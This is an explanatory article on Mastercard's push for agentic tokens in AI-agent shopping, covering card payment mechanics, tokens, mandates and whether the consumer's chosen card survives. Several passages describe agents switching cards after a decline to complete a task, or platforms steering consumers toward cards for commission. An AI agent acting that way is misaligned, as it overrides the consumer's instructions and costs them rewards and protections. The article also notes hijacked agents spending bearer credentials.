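# Mastercard's case for tokenized card payments in purchases made by AI agents

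## What Mastercard said in October 2026, and how a card payment works

An AI shopping agent is software that uses an AI model to find products and can buy them for a person. Payment companies call this kind of shopping agentic commerce. The agent needs a way to pay, and *How Mastercard plans to compete in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that banks, financial technology firms and card networks are competing for the revenue from providing one.

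Mastercard runs one of the largest card networks. It passes payment messages between the shopper's bank and the store's bank and works out what each owes the other, but it does not lend to shoppers or hold their accounts. The trade publication PYMNTS reported Mastercard's position on shopping agents on 29 October 2026, the day the company published its third-quarter results. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants agents to use "tokenized versions of consumers' chosen cards", which would preserve the "payment preferences, rewards and controls" attached to those accounts. "Tokenized" here means that the agent pays with a substitute number from the card network and never handles the actual card number.

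That wording is PYMNTS's summary, not a quotation from Mastercard's management. Chief executive Michael Miebach was vaguer in the earnings release. Rijo (2026), in *Mastercard revenue gains 14% to $9.8bn as services rise 19%*, quotes him listing "advancing Agentic Commerce" next to a new platform for moving money across currencies. Miebach also named a partnership with OpenAI and the company's tools for agent payments as sources of growth, according to Moadel (2026), in *Mastercard Rises 4% on Revenue and EPS Beat Led by Value-Added Services*. PYMNTS has a working relationship with Mastercard, and the two convened a roundtable on agentic commerce that PYMNTS (2026) wrote up in September.

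Still, the summary is probably accurate, because two Mastercard executives had told PYMNTS similar things in the preceding six weeks. One theme of *Mastercard Says Consumer Choice at the Center of Agent Pay* (2026), PYMNTS's interview with the company's US co-president Chiro Aikat, was that agents will have to consider airline miles, rewards and return policies before they buy. In October, chief digital officer Pablo Fourez went further, saying that AI could recommend which card or account to use based on benefits, offers, available credit and the consumer's finances, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Bets Shoppers Will Trust AI Agents One Purchase at a Time* (2026). A "chosen" card may therefore be one that the agent recommended rather than one that the consumer picked independently.

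Mastercard has an interest in agents paying by card because more card purchases mean more transactions and more revenue. In the quarter, it routed 49.3 billion transactions and took in $9.8 billion of revenue. Rijo points out that the results give no revenue figure for its AI shopping tools, so outsiders can only guess how much agents contribute so far.

### How the position developed

Mastercard launched Agent Pay, its program for payments by AI agents, in April 2025. Before an agent can pay, it must be a registered agent, meaning the network has checked and listed it. It must then pay with an agentic token, a substitute card number for that agent's use.

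Six months later, on the earnings call of 30 October 2025, Miebach told analysts that the first agentic transaction had taken place on the network "this quarter", according to Digital Commerce 360. Cardholders at U.S. Bank and Citibank could already use Agent Pay. Mastercard planned to enable it in November for the other US banks that issue its cards, and to begin a global rollout in early 2026. Miebach also said on the call that all this would be "very hard to do for local payment networks", which compete with Mastercard. Mastercard sells consulting and technology as well as running its network, and American Banker's *Mastercard makes agentic AI a star of its services strategy* described the company as expecting the complexity of agent payments to bring that business new work.

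Miebach had earlier reported that agents could pay by card. On 30 July 2026 he went further, telling analysts, "We expect cards will prevail in an agentic world," as quoted in Digital Transactions' *Mastercard Focuses on Gains in Crypto And Agentic Commerce* (2026). PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says Cards Will Power the Prompt Economy* (2026) gives his reasons. He argued that AI models may change how people decide what to buy, but merchants will still want a payment method that works everywhere and behaves predictably, and consumers will still need a way to challenge purchases that software made for them. Cards already have the chargeback, a procedure that returns a disputed payment to the cardholder. Mastercard also developed Verifiable Intent with Google, a specification for recording what a consumer allowed an agent to buy. Miebach said it would let a cardholder say "I never wanted to buy this"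 and have the existing procedure handle the dispute.

These are decent reasons to expect agents to use cards, but weaker reasons to expect them to use *the consumer's own* card. The company running the agent could open a card for the purpose and top it up from the consumer's bank account, and that card would also come with wide acceptance and chargeback rights. Mastercard's October position is narrower than its July one and easier to test, because it names specific features, such as rewards and controls, that must be preserved when software makes the payment.

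Sachin Mehra, then Mastercard's chief financial officer, wrote in July 2026 that the company was scaling Agent Pay through live transactions around the world. *Earnings review* (Mehra, 2026) gives no count of these transactions, but it reports more than 175 billion across Mastercard's whole network in the previous year. Merchants and the firms that process their payments still need to prepare for tokenized agent purchases, according to PYMNTS's *Payment Networks Earnings* (2026), a roundup of the card networks' results from early November.

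### A pair of running shoes

Suppose a consumer asks an agent to buy running shoes from any of three named stores for no more than $150, including delivery, and to pay with a particular credit card that earns 2% back. The agent finds a pair at one of the stores for $139.50, including delivery and tax. If the purchase goes through on that card, the consumer earns $2.79 in rewards.

In an ordinary card payment, the bank that approves the charge sees only some of the details it would need to check the request's conditions. It sees the amount, so it could in principle notice a charge above $150. It also sees the merchant's name and a code for the type of business, so it could notice the wrong store. It normally does not see which items are being bought. A $139.50 charge at a sporting goods store looks the same to the bank whether the agent bought running shoes or a tent.

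### The parties to a card payment

It helps to start with the version that has no agent in it, where the consumer goes to the store's website and types in the card details. Besides the consumer and the merchant, these businesses take part:

- The issuer is the bank that gave the consumer the card. It sets the credit limit, decides whether to approve each payment, sends the bill and runs the rewards scheme.
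- The acquirer is the merchant's bank for card payments. It collects the money on the merchant's behalf, and it is answerable to the network for what the merchant does.
- The processor is the firm that passes the merchant's payment messages to the network. Often one company does the work of both processor and acquirer, and a small merchant may never notice the difference.
- The network, here Mastercard, connects thousands of issuers with thousands of acquirers and writes the rules that all of them follow.

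The network's rules make the arrangement useful. The shoe store has no contract with the consumer's bank and has probably never dealt with it. It accepts the card because its acquirer and the issuer have both agreed to the network's rules, which determine who pays whom and who bears the loss when something goes wrong.

### Authorization, clearing and settlement

In a card payment, the money usually moves a day or more after the approval, though the payment feels instant to the shopper.

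Authorization is the issuer's approval of the payment. For the shoes it goes like this:

1. The consumer enters the card number, the expiry date and the three-digit security code in the store's checkout form.
2. The store's processor puts these into a message with the amount, $139.50, and the merchant's identity, and sends it to the network.
3. The network reads the first digits of the card number, which identify the issuer, and forwards the message there.
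4. The issuer checks that the account is open, that the security code is right and that the consumer has at least $139.50 of credit left. It also runs the payment through a fraud model, which scores how unusual the purchase looks for this cardholder.
5. The issuer sends back an approval or a refusal, and the answer returns along the same path to the store.

The exchange takes a second or two. At the end, the issuer has set aside $139.50 of the consumer's credit limit and the store has good reason to believe it will get paid, but no money has moved. If the store never follows up, the hold lapses and the consumer owes nothing.

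The next step, clearing, begins when the store submits the payment for collection. A store that ships goods normally waits until the parcel leaves the warehouse, then submits the payment, usually in a batch with the rest of the day's sales. The acquirer sends the network a record of each sale with its final amount. The network calculates the fees due and passes the record to the issuer, which posts the charge to the consumer's account, and the banking app stops showing it as "pending".

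Settlement is the movement of money between the banks. The network adds up what each bank owes and is due across all of that day's transactions, instead of sending $139.50 for each pair of shoes. Each bank then pays or receives the difference, and the acquirer credits the merchant.

The merchant receives less than $139.50. The largest deduction is interchange, the fee that the merchant's side pays to the issuer on each card payment. Rates vary by country, by type of merchant and by type of card, and cards with generous rewards tend to carry higher ones. Suppose that interchange on this card is 2.2% and that the network and the acquirer together take another 0.3%. The $139.50 then divides as follows:

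| | Amount |
|---|---|
| The consumer owes the issuer | $139.50 |
| The issuer keeps as interchange | $3.07 |
| The network and the acquirer keep | $0.42 |
| The merchant receives | $136.01 |
| The issuer credits to the consumer as rewards | $2.79 |

The rates are invented, but the proportions are realistic for a US rewards card. Most of the interchange goes to the consumer as rewards, leaving the issuer 28 cents before interest, fraud and bad debts. The merchant in effect funds the consumer's 2%, so a consumer who chose a card for its rewards and a merchant who wants a cheaper way to get paid want different things from an agent. US merchants have been suing over these fees for two decades. Mastercard's third-quarter results included $74 million for litigation, which Rijo reports was mainly for settlements with merchants who had opted out of the class action.

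### Network tokens

The first step in the sequence above is the weak point. The card number identifies the account, and at many websites anyone who has that number and a few other details printed on the card can charge the account. Thieves therefore have reason to steal from any merchant that stores card numbers for returning customers, and a number stolen from one store works at others. In late 2013, thieves took the details of about 40 million cards from the US retailer Target.

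Card networks responded by making the number that merchants hold less useful. EMVCo, a standards body that the major card networks own, published its first tokenization framework in March 2014. Apple Pay launched that October and used network tokens from the start.

A network token is a number that the card network issues to stand in for a real card number. It has the same format as a card number, so merchants' forms and databases accept it without changes, but it comes from ranges that the networks reserve for tokens. The network records which card each token belongs to and the limits on the token's use. For example, a token might work only from one phone or only at one merchant, and the network refuses it anywhere else.

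The word "token" has a second meaning in payments, and the two are easy to confuse. Many processors store card numbers for their merchants and give each merchant a reference code, also called a token, to use in place of the number. That code works only within the processor's systems, so the processor has to replace it with the card number before sending the payment on. With a network token, the merchant, the processor and the acquirer can all handle the payment without having the card number.

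When a consumer adds a card to a phone wallet, the wallet company sends the card details to the network, and the network asks the issuer whether to go ahead. The issuer may want more evidence first, typically a one-time code that it texts to the number it has on file. If the issuer agrees, the network creates a token for that card on that phone. One card can have many tokens, such as one for a phone, one for a watch and one for each of several online stores. A consumer who loses the phone can cancel its token, and the card and its other tokens will keep working.

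Tokens also keep stored cards working after an issuer replaces a lost or expired card, because the network can link the existing token to the new card number. A streaming service that holds the token keeps charging the right account, and the customer doesn't have to enter the new card details.

### Cryptograms

A token alone would be only a modest improvement, because a thief could copy it as easily as the card number. The limits on its use help, but the network also needs a way to verify that a message comes from the phone or merchant the token belongs to. The cryptogram, a code computed for one transaction, provides that verification.

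In a phone wallet, the phone holds a secret key that the network can also derive. When the consumer pays in a shop, the phone computes, in outline,

cryptogram = MAC(key; amount, counter, random number from the terminal)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a function whose output nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The phone sends the result along with the token. The network does the same calculation and compares the answers. A thief who records the message gains very little, since the counter goes up with every payment and the next terminal will supply a different random number. Changing the amount in transit also makes the comparison fail.

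An online store that keeps a customer's card on file has no such phone to rely on, so the store or its processor proves its identity to the network and requests a new cryptogram each time the customer buys something. Charges that the store starts itself, such as a monthly renewal, generally don't need a new cryptogram because the customer initially agreed to them. The exact inputs used to calculate the cryptogram differ between these cases.

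If the consumer buys the shoes with a token, only the steps between the store and the issuer change. The store's processor sends the network a token and a cryptogram instead of a card number and a security code. The network checks the cryptogram and the token's limits, looks up the real card number and forwards the request to the issuer. The issuer makes its decision on the same account as before, with the same credit limit and fraud model, and the charge appears on the same bill. The consumer should still earn the 2%, because the issuer calculates rewards from purchases on that account. This is the mechanical basis for Mastercard's claim that a tokenized card can preserve what came with the original, although it is harder to establish whether everything the consumer values about a card survives.

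A valid cryptogram is evidence of who is using the token, but not that the cardholder wants the purchase. The difference rarely matters with a phone wallet, because the consumer who unlocks the phone with a face or fingerprint is at the till and can see what is being bought. It matters much more with an agent, which could be entitled to its token, produce a valid cryptogram and still buy the tent. To catch that, somebody in the payment chain would need to know what the consumer had asked for. Merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information today, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). Twelve years after its first tokenization framework, EMVCo is developing a framework to give them access to that information.

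## Issuing a payment token to an agent

An agent platform, the company that runs a shopping agent, needs more than a consumer's card number to get an agentic token. Mastercard has to accept the agent first, and somebody has to establish that the consumer is the cardholder. Basis Theory, which stores card details for other businesses and connects agent platforms to Mastercard and Visa, describes the procedure in detail in *Agentic Payments* and its companion guides. Most of the worked examples use a Visa card, and other companies may arrange some steps differently.

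### Registering the agent

In *Mastercard x Checkout* (Dougall, 2025), Mastercard's Pablo Fourez calls registration "Know Your Agent", a name modelled on the "know your customer" checks that banks run on new account holders. In *Scaling agentic commerce with trust*, Fourez (2025) writes that Mastercard identifies each agent uniquely, so that everyone who handles a payment can tell that an agent made it.

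According to Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for online stores, an agent must meet four requirements to be certified. It must confirm who the consumer is and get explicit permission before buying. It must pay with tokens and never store card numbers. It must also follow privacy rules and record exactly what the consumer asked for, including quantities and constraints. Mastercard then adds the agent to a registry that merchants can consult.

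Accurate recording is probably the hardest of these to certify. A check at sign-up can confirm that the platform records requests in the right format, but it is weaker evidence that the AI model will understand the next request, especially after the platform replaces the model.

A small developer may never deal with Mastercard, because Basis Theory holds the network agreements and the registrations needed to request tokens, and developers build on these. In Basis Theory's current system, naming the agent behind a purchase is optional and gives the agent no authority. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a registration covers one assistant or every assistant a developer builds.

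Many agents are not registered. Mastercard's *Developer Playbook on Preparing for Agentic Commerce* gives the examples of OpenClaw, Agent Zero and Hermes Agent, open-source agents that consumers run on their own devices. It also lists ChatGPT's agent mode and Gemini Shopping as lacking network credentials, although the Level 1 guide names ChatGPT and Gemini as platforms that request tokens. A company may have registered one of its services and not another, so a well-known name doesn't guarantee that a particular agent can get a token.

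### Adding a card

The consumer next chooses a card in the platform's app and enters its details. With Basis Theory, the form fields send the card number straight to Basis Theory's storage, and the platform receives only a reference code. The platform then registers that code for use by agents, along with the consumer's email address. The agent never handles the card number, but Basis Theory becomes one more company that stores it.

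Mastercard then creates a token for the card, much as it does for a phone wallet. For cards that online stores keep on file, it first checks that the card is eligible and asks the issuer to agree "as necessary", according to Mastercard's *MDES for Merchants*. Agentic tokens build on the same technology, so the steps are probably similar.

Mastercard's *May 2026 Pre-Release Notes* describe a change, scheduled for 13 May 2026, that lets an issuer give a reason when it refuses a token. The change also lets the issuer see details of an existing token when somebody uses that token to set up a new one. This could help the issuer stop a thief who has taken over one token from creating others.

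### Checking that the consumer is the cardholder

Logging in to an agent platform is weak evidence that the user is the cardholder. A thief who has bought a stolen card number can open an account and add the card. The issuer is better able to catch this because it normally has the real cardholder's phone number or email address.

Mastercard offers a service called Authentication Facilitator to companies that request tokens. When a company asks for a cardholder to be authenticated, Mastercard generates a code and tells the issuer to deliver it to the cardholder. The cardholder then types the code into the company's app. The issuer doesn't have to share the cardholder's contact details. Mastercard allows this only in business situations it has approved.

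Platforms that use Basis Theory open a window that Mastercard runs. The cardholder confirms there with a one-time code or a passkey, a cryptographic key on their device that a fingerprint or face scan can unlock. Basis Theory then gets the result from Mastercard's servers, so a tampered browser can't fake a successful confirmation.

Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases* documents the company's older system, in which the cardholder must pass a check when adding the card and another for each permission to spend. The newer system skips the first check, so a thief could register a stolen card but would still have to pass a cardholder check before getting anything spendable from Mastercard's program.

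According to Mastercard's guide for stores, the agent platform should confirm the consumer's identity through its own systems. In countries that require two-factor checks, the platform must also get the consumer's consent to the specific merchant and amount. This can be consistent with Mastercard or the issuer carrying out the check, if the platform is responsible for making sure it happens. The platform's own login would not be enough to solve the problem of stolen cards.

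### Getting a credential for one purchase

In Basis Theory's system, the platform must record a consumer mandate before an agent can spend with a registered card. The mandate defines what the agent may buy and within what limits. Under the company's *Agentic Payments Implementation*, it includes an amount, one named merchant, a plain description of the purchase and an expiry time. After the cardholder confirms the mandate, the platform requests a payment credential for the checkout amount. The agent receives either a card-style number with a one-time security code or a network token with a cryptogram.

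At this point the parties hold different data:

- The consumer has the same card as before and can see the linked card in the platform's app.
- The agent platform has a reference to the card, some of its digits, its expiry date and the mandate. It also has the credential until the agent uses it.
- Basis Theory has the real card number, the consumer's email address and the mandate. It keeps a record of each credential's amount and time, but not the credential itself.
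- Mastercard has the link between the token and the card number, the agent's registration and its own copy of the mandate.
- The issuer has the account and the cardholder's contact details, and it can look up the tokens attached to the card.
- The merchant has no payment data until the agent reaches the checkout.

### Issuing the token for the running shoes

Suppose the platform in the running-shoe example uses Basis Theory. The purchase might then go as follows:

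1. On Monday, the consumer adds the card that earns 2% back. Basis Theory stores the number, and Mastercard creates a token for it with the issuer's agreement.
2. On Tuesday, the consumer asks for the shoes. The agent searches the three stores and finds the pair for $139.50.
3. The platform records a mandate for up to $150 at that store, which expires at midnight.
4. The platform sends the consumer a link. The consumer opens Mastercard's window and confirms the mandate.
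5. The platform requests a credential for $139.50, Mastercard issues it, and the agent takes it to the checkout.

Basis Theory deducts the money from the mandate at step 5, before the store has charged anything. It calculates what is left as

available = amount − spent − reserved

where "reserved" covers a request still in progress. The shoe mandate has $150 − $139.50 = $10.50 left. If the payment then fails, say because the delivery address looks suspicious, the agent can't get a second credential for the shoes. Basis Theory won't put the $139.50 back, because it has no view of what happened at the store and can't prove that the credential went unused. Nor can the platform raise the limit once the agent has used part of it. The consumer has to confirm a new mandate.

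Each mandate covers only one merchant, but the consumer named three stores. Approving all three in advance would take three mandates and three confirmations, and would let the agent spend up to $450 on a request for one $150 pair of shoes. The platform avoids this by searching before it asks for approval, but the consumer then has to be available when the agent finds the shoes.

### Limits on a token

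Mastercard's documentation describes limits on a token by merchant, amount and time window, and Mastercard can also make a token single-use. The network can refuse a payment if the merchant, amount or date in the payment message falls outside the limits it recorded, and it can reject a single-use token the second time it appears. The limits on a given token depend on what the consumer permitted.

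Mastercard starts restricting tokens by agent when it issues them, because it gives them only to registered agents. A second agent that copied a token's number would also need a new cryptogram or security code for its own purchase, which it would have to get through the company that requested the token. Mastercard's list of configurable limits covers merchant, amount and time window but not the agent, so the protection against use by another agent seems to come from how the network issues tokens.

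Other limits appear only in secondary accounts. Eco, a payments company, describes agentic tokens that work for a single session. Another Eco article adds limits by merchant category and says the token is cryptographically bound to the consumer's policy. Developers should check these limits with Mastercard before relying on them. Basis Theory, which connects platforms to Agent Pay, offers no mandate that covers a whole merchant category.

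Even a documented limit can fail if the data behind it is wrong. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce*, the next part of its guide for stores, describes a criminal who copies a well-known retailer's site at a slightly different web address. If the agent mistakes the copy for the real store, the platform may name the criminal's business in the mandate, and the merchant limit then won't stop the payment. Mastercard is developing a way for merchants to prove their identity to agents, but it is not yet mandatory.

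When it launched Agent Pay, Mastercard promised consumers "complete control over what the agent is allowed to purchase". Limits on the token can't deliver that alone, because an agent could buy the wrong item from the right store at the right price and still satisfy all of them.

### Suspending and revoking a token

A consumer can cancel a single mandate or remove the card from the platform. In Basis Theory's system, cancelling a mandate stops the agent from getting new credentials under it. Removing the card cancels every mandate that depends on it, including the copies that Mastercard holds. Mandates also expire and can't be revived, so the permission eventually ends even if the consumer does nothing.

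Issuers can find, activate and update tokens through Mastercard's customer service system. The network can also suspend a card's registration with an agent, for example after the cardholder reports the card lost or stolen, as Basis Theory's *Enrollments* explains.

The issuer and the company that requested the token can each suspend a Mastercard token for a card stored at a merchant, according to documentation from Prepaid Financial Services. Each can lift only its own suspension, so a token that both have suspended stays blocked until both lift theirs. Agentic tokens seem likely to follow the same rule, in which case an agent platform could not reactivate a token that the issuer had suspended.

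None of this undoes a payment that the issuer has already authorized. A consumer who removes the card an hour after the agent buys the shoes still has to cancel the order, return the shoes or dispute the charge.

### Cards already stored at a merchant

Mastercard says an agent must submit an agentic token even when the consumer already has a card saved at the store, as many shoppers do. The agent may log in to the consumer's account to buy the shoes, but it may not charge the saved card, even though that would be the quickest way to buy them.

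Mastercard argues that without a token issued to the agent, the card issuer could not recognize the purchase as an agent's. When a store charges a saved card, it sends the card number or a token that belongs to the store. The issuer receives the same kind of message whether the consumer or an agent placed the order, so it can't apply checks meant for agents. Mastercard expects more declined payments, fraud alerts and difficult disputes as a result.

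This is a good reason to label payments made by agents, but an agentic token is not the only possible label. A store that recognized the agent at login could mark an ordinary saved-card payment as made by an agent. However, the issuer would have to trust the store's label, and the payment would lack an agentic token's limits. The rule also suits Mastercard commercially, because it requires a token from its program even where a working card is already on file. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (2026) describes control of this token layer as the strategic prize in agent payments.

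Mastercard may have been more open to saved cards at first. Dougall suggested in August 2025 that linking a consumer's store accounts to an agent could make it easier to pay with the cards saved in those accounts, because Mastercard could turn the cards into tokens.

Compliance depends on the agent platforms, since Mastercard tells merchants they do not need to do anything. Agents such as OpenClaw are outside the program. For these, Mastercard suggests that stores might require the user to sign in before checkout, to link the visit to a known customer. But the signed-in account contains the user's saved cards, so issuers will probably continue to see some agent purchases that look like ordinary ones.

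### Other credentials an agent might hold

Registered agents have to use agentic tokens for Agent Pay, but several other credentials could technically pay for the shoes.

The consumer could give the agent the card number to type in. VGS, a company that stores payment data, already sells a service that lets agents pay with either a full card number or an ordinary network token, according to its *Agentic Commerce Hub for Agents*.

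When a merchant stores a card, the risk depends on what it keeps. Merchants can have Mastercard convert their existing card numbers to network tokens in bulk, as Mastercard's *Token Requestor Initiated Tokenization* describes. Processors can also request tokens for merchants. PYMNTS's *Fiserv Integrates Mastercard Agent Pay Into Merchant Platform* reports that Fiserv will do this through Mastercard's Secure Card on File product. Merchants on Mastercard's older token service must move to Secure Card on File by 31 December 2026, when the older service closes, according to Mastercard's *MDES Digital Enablement API*.

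The one-time cryptogram stops a thief from replaying a phone-wallet token, as the payments company Solidgate notes. It also makes the token awkward for an agent on a distant server to use, because the phone has to produce the cryptogram, usually after its owner unlocks it.

A virtual card number has no plastic card. Some banks offer virtual numbers for a customer's existing account. Other virtual numbers belong to a new card that the agent platform opens and funds, an arrangement that Basis Theory contrasts with Agent Pay. The new card's issuer may know that it created the card for an agent, but the consumer's own bank sees only a transfer to the platform.

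Stripe, a large payment processor, issues Shared Payment Tokens. Each token works for one business that receives payments through Stripe. These tokens are the faster option to set up because Stripe requires no confirmation from the cardholder, but Mastercard does not enforce the mandate.

| Credential | Who issues it | Can the issuer see that an agent is buying? | What could a thief do with it? |
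|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic token | Mastercard | Yes | Spend it within its limits, such as once at the named store |
| Typed card number | The consumer's bank | No | Use it at many online stores until the bank blocks it |
| Card stored at a merchant | The consumer's bank, or the network if the store uses tokens | No | Order from that store through the customer's account, or use a stolen card number elsewhere |
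| Phone-wallet token | The network, with the bank's agreement | No, it sees a wallet payment | Very little without the unlocked phone |
| Virtual card number | The consumer's bank, or a card issuer working with the platform | Only if it created the card for an agent | Spend up to the card's limit or balance |
| Stripe Shared Payment Token | Stripe | Depends on what Stripe passes on | Spend it at the one business it names, up to its amount |

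Mastercard makes a stronger claim about agentic tokens than the one in the table, telling merchants that "even a compromised agent yields no usable payment data". That is true of the card number, but Basis Theory warns developers to treat the credentials it issues as bearer credentials, which anyone who has them may be able to spend. Someone who takes over the agent between step 5 and the checkout has a working credential for $139.50 at the shoe store. A stolen card number could cause a much larger loss.

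The consumer may not know which credential the agent is using. Basis Theory can register one Mastercard card for both Agent Pay and Stripe's tokens, and the platform chooses between them for each purchase. If the platform chooses Stripe's token, the consumer does not see Mastercard's confirmation window, and the platform and the ordinary fraud checks of Stripe and the issuer have to catch a stolen card.

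## Keeping the consumer's chosen card through the purchase

An agent can buy exactly the right shoes and still pay from the wrong account. Mastercard's claim is that tokenized cards keep the consumer's choice of card intact, along with its rewards and controls. Anyone willing to make a small purchase can check this at a particular agent checkout by asking five questions:

1. Does the money come from the account the consumer chose?
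2. Does the consumer get that card's rewards and purchase benefits?
3. Do the issuer's spending controls and alerts still work?
4. Does the store recognize the customer and credit the right loyalty account?
5. Can the consumer change the card before the agent pays?

Loyalty accounts belong to stores, so a card network can't preserve them on its own. Losing a member discount can cost a consumer more than losing the card's rewards. PYMNTS reports that Mastercard's Chiro Aikat expects loyalty, trust, ease of use and control to help determine whether consumers adopt agent shopping.

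### Which account pays

The issuer's app is the best place to check which account was charged. A store's receipt may show the last four digits of the token, which can differ from those on the card, as with some phone wallets. The app also shows who received the payment.

The simplest way for a purchase to go on the wrong card is for the platform to charge the default card. A consumer who linked two cards months ago may not remember which one the platform uses first. In PYMNTS's *Mastercard Wants to Teach AI Agents How to Spend* (2026), Sherri Haymond, who heads digital commercialization at Mastercard, names Google as a platform where "real commerce" through agents already happens. PYMNTS's *Mastercard’s Sherri Haymond on Letting AI Shop While Consumers Stay in Charge* (2026) adds Amazon, which has also put agent-assisted shopping inside an interface people already use. Both companies store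 cards for many customers, so an agent's first purchase may go on a card the consumer saved years ago for something else.

A platform may also promote its own wallet. This does no harm if the wallet passes a token for the chosen card to the store, because the issuer then sees a purchase at that store. Other wallets pay the store from a balance and collect the money from the consumer separately, so the chosen card may not be used for the purchase.

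A declined payment could also lead an agent to switch cards. Suppose the issuer's fraud model declines the $139.50 payment for the shoes. An agent built to finish its task might try the next card on the list, and the consumer, having received the shoes, might not notice for weeks. A platform that takes the choice of card seriously would ask the consumer before trying another one.

Finally, the platform can buy the shoes itself and resell them to the consumer. This makes it the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale and charges the card. The money comes from the chosen account, but the issuer sees a purchase from the platform instead of the shoe store. The consumer should still earn a flat 2% reward, but might lose a bonus for a type of store, because issuers normally award those bonuses according to the merchant's business code. A card that pays 5% at sporting goods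 stores and 1% elsewhere would earn $6.98 if the store charged it, but $1.40 if the platform charged it as a general retailer.

It is harder to tell from outside whether a platform is steering consumers on purpose. Platforms have the means to do so, since Basis Theory's system already lets a platform choose between Mastercard's token and Stripe's for each purchase, and Mastercard's Pablo Fourez expects AI to recommend which card to use. Neither fact shows how often an agent switches a consumer to another card for the platform's benefit.

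An auditor could measure whether an agent steers consumers toward particular cards by giving it the same request many times with the same linked cards. Each trial would vary the order of the cards, their rewards or whether the platform earns a commission on one of them. If the commission changes the agent's choice while the consumer's costs and benefits stay the same, the agent is steering.

Showing the consumer the card before the purchase would catch many of these failures. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's shopping agent, Muse, goes through the checkout but leaves the final approval to the user. An approval screen helps with the choice of card only if it names the card and the user reads it.

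### Paying for the running shoes in two ways

In the first version of the purchase, the agent pays with an agentic token for the card that earns 2%. The issuer charges $139.50 to the consumer's account and credits $2.79, so the shoes cost $136.71. The bill arrives weeks later. If the card comes with an extended warranty or theft cover for new purchases, that coverage should also apply, since the issuer sees an ordinary purchase on the account. The consumer may need an itemized receipt to make a claim, so the agent should pass on the store's receipt.

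In the second version, the platform opens a prepaid card and loads it with $150 from the consumer's bank account to cover the limit in the request. The agent spends $139.50 of that on the shoes. The consumer earns no rewards, so the shoes cost $2.79 more than in the first version. The remaining $10.50 stays on the prepaid card until the platform returns it or the agent spends it. The bank sees a $150 transfer to the platform. The credit card's issuer has no record of the purchase, so that card's warranty and theft cover can't apply. The prepaid card has its own dispute rights, which may be weaker.

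Loading the prepaid card from the credit card wouldn't reliably fix this. Many card agreements treat such a load like a cash withdrawal, which earns no rewards and can incur a fee.

The advantage of a prepaid card is that a hijacked agent can't spend more than the balance, however badly the platform has set its other limits. The card can also be profitable for the platform. If it earned the same 2.2% interchange as the rewards card, its issuer would collect $3.07 with no rewards to pay for, and could share some of that with the platform.

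Mastercard now offers a payment option that could fit either version. Sataua reports that the option, introduced on 17 September 2026, lets a person give an agent a virtual card. The cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the retailers or require approval before checkout. It seems to be the same product as the one in PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026), which Mastercard developed with Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure provider. The consumer keeps the chosen card's rewards only if the virtual card is another number for that same account, and should check this before using it.

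The table compares the two versions with a purchase in which the platform is the merchant of record.

| Question | Agentic token for the chosen card | Platform resells the shoes and charges the chosen card | Prepaid card loaded from a bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the chosen account pay? | Yes | Yes, but it pays the platform | No |
| What are the rewards? | $2.79 | $2.79, though a card with store bonuses could earn less | None |
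| Do the issuer's controls and alerts work? | Yes, and the issuer sees the store's name | Partly, because the issuer sees the platform's name | No, although the prepaid card may have its own |
| Does the store recognize the customer? | Only if the agent identifies the customer | Only if the platform passes on the customer's details | Only if the agent identifies the customer |
| Can the consumer change the card? | Yes, if the platform asks before paying | Yes, if the platform asks before paying | Only if the platform offers another way to pay |

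### Controls, alerts and changing the card

The issuer's existing controls should mostly work without new technology. If a consumer has locked a card or capped its online spending, the issuer applies that rule during authorization, after the network has matched the token to the account. Alerts work the same way. The easiest test is to lock the card and ask the agent to buy something cheap. The payment should fail, and the agent should not pay with a different card.

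Controls specific to agents need more work. If a consumer might want a text message whenever an agent spends more than $50, but not for purchases made in person, the issuer would have to recognize agentic tokens and build that setting into its app. American Express has an advantage because it is usually both the network and the issuer. According to Mastercard's own guide for stores, American Express cardholders can use the Amex app to authorize particular agents, see every link between an agent and their account, and review agents' upcoming purchases. Mastercard relies on thousands of banks to build their own versions, so its cardholders may get quite different controls depending on their bank.

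Limits set on the agent platform are useful, but they are not what Mastercard promised to preserve. They belong to the platform and the token, so a consumer who switches to another agent has to set them again, whereas the issuer's limits stay with the account.

Changing the card should be easy before the consumer approves the purchase. After that, it probably takes a new mandate and another confirmation, at least in Basis Theory's system, where each mandate depends on a registered card. The consumer's choice is also limited to the card networks the platform supports. Agent Pay issues tokens for Mastercard cards, so a consumer who prefers a Visa card needs a platform that has also connected to Visa's program.

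### The store's loyalty account

Suppose the shoe store gives members $10 off, and the $139.50 price includes that discount. An agent that shops anonymously would pay $149.50, which is within the $150 limit. The consumer would lose $10, more than three times the value of the card's rewards, and no payment control would flag the purchase.

Mastercard warns stores that every agent visit looks like an anonymous session unless they have a way to recognize the customer behind it. Without one, they can't apply member discounts, award points or use the customer's purchase history. Mastercard proposes that a certified agent send the store a signed identity token identifying the consumer the agent represents. The store then looks up that consumer in its records and applies the usual benefits.

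The lookup can go wrong even when the signature is valid. The identifier in the token will usually be new to the store, so the store has to match it to an existing customer using other details, such as an email address. A consumer who joined the loyalty scheme with an old email address may end up with two accounts and the points for the shoes in the wrong one. Mastercard advises stores to offer to link the accounts and to save the link for future visits.

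The agent can also log in to the consumer's store account. That should restore the member price, but the agent must still pay with its own token rather than the card saved in the account.

Mastercard lists personalized pricing among the benefits to stores of recognizing the consumer, but a store that knows who is shopping could offer a smaller discount as well as a larger one. An agent looking for the best price might therefore check the price anonymously first, then identify the customer and see whether the price falls. If the agent asks to use loyalty points, Mastercard recommends that the store confirm this with the consumer through the agent. That seems wise, since people often save points for something in particular.

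### When the instruction is to pay the cheapest way

When the consumer names a card, it is clear what the agent should preserve. But suppose the consumer says only "pay the cheapest way" and normally uses the card that earns 2%.

In the earlier breakdown of the card payment, the store receives $136.01 of the $139.50. It would be no worse off if it sold the shoes for $136.01 to someone paying by bank transfer, assuming that the transfer costs it nothing. The consumer's cost after rewards would be:

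- card: $139.50 − $2.79 = $136.71
- bank transfer: $136.01

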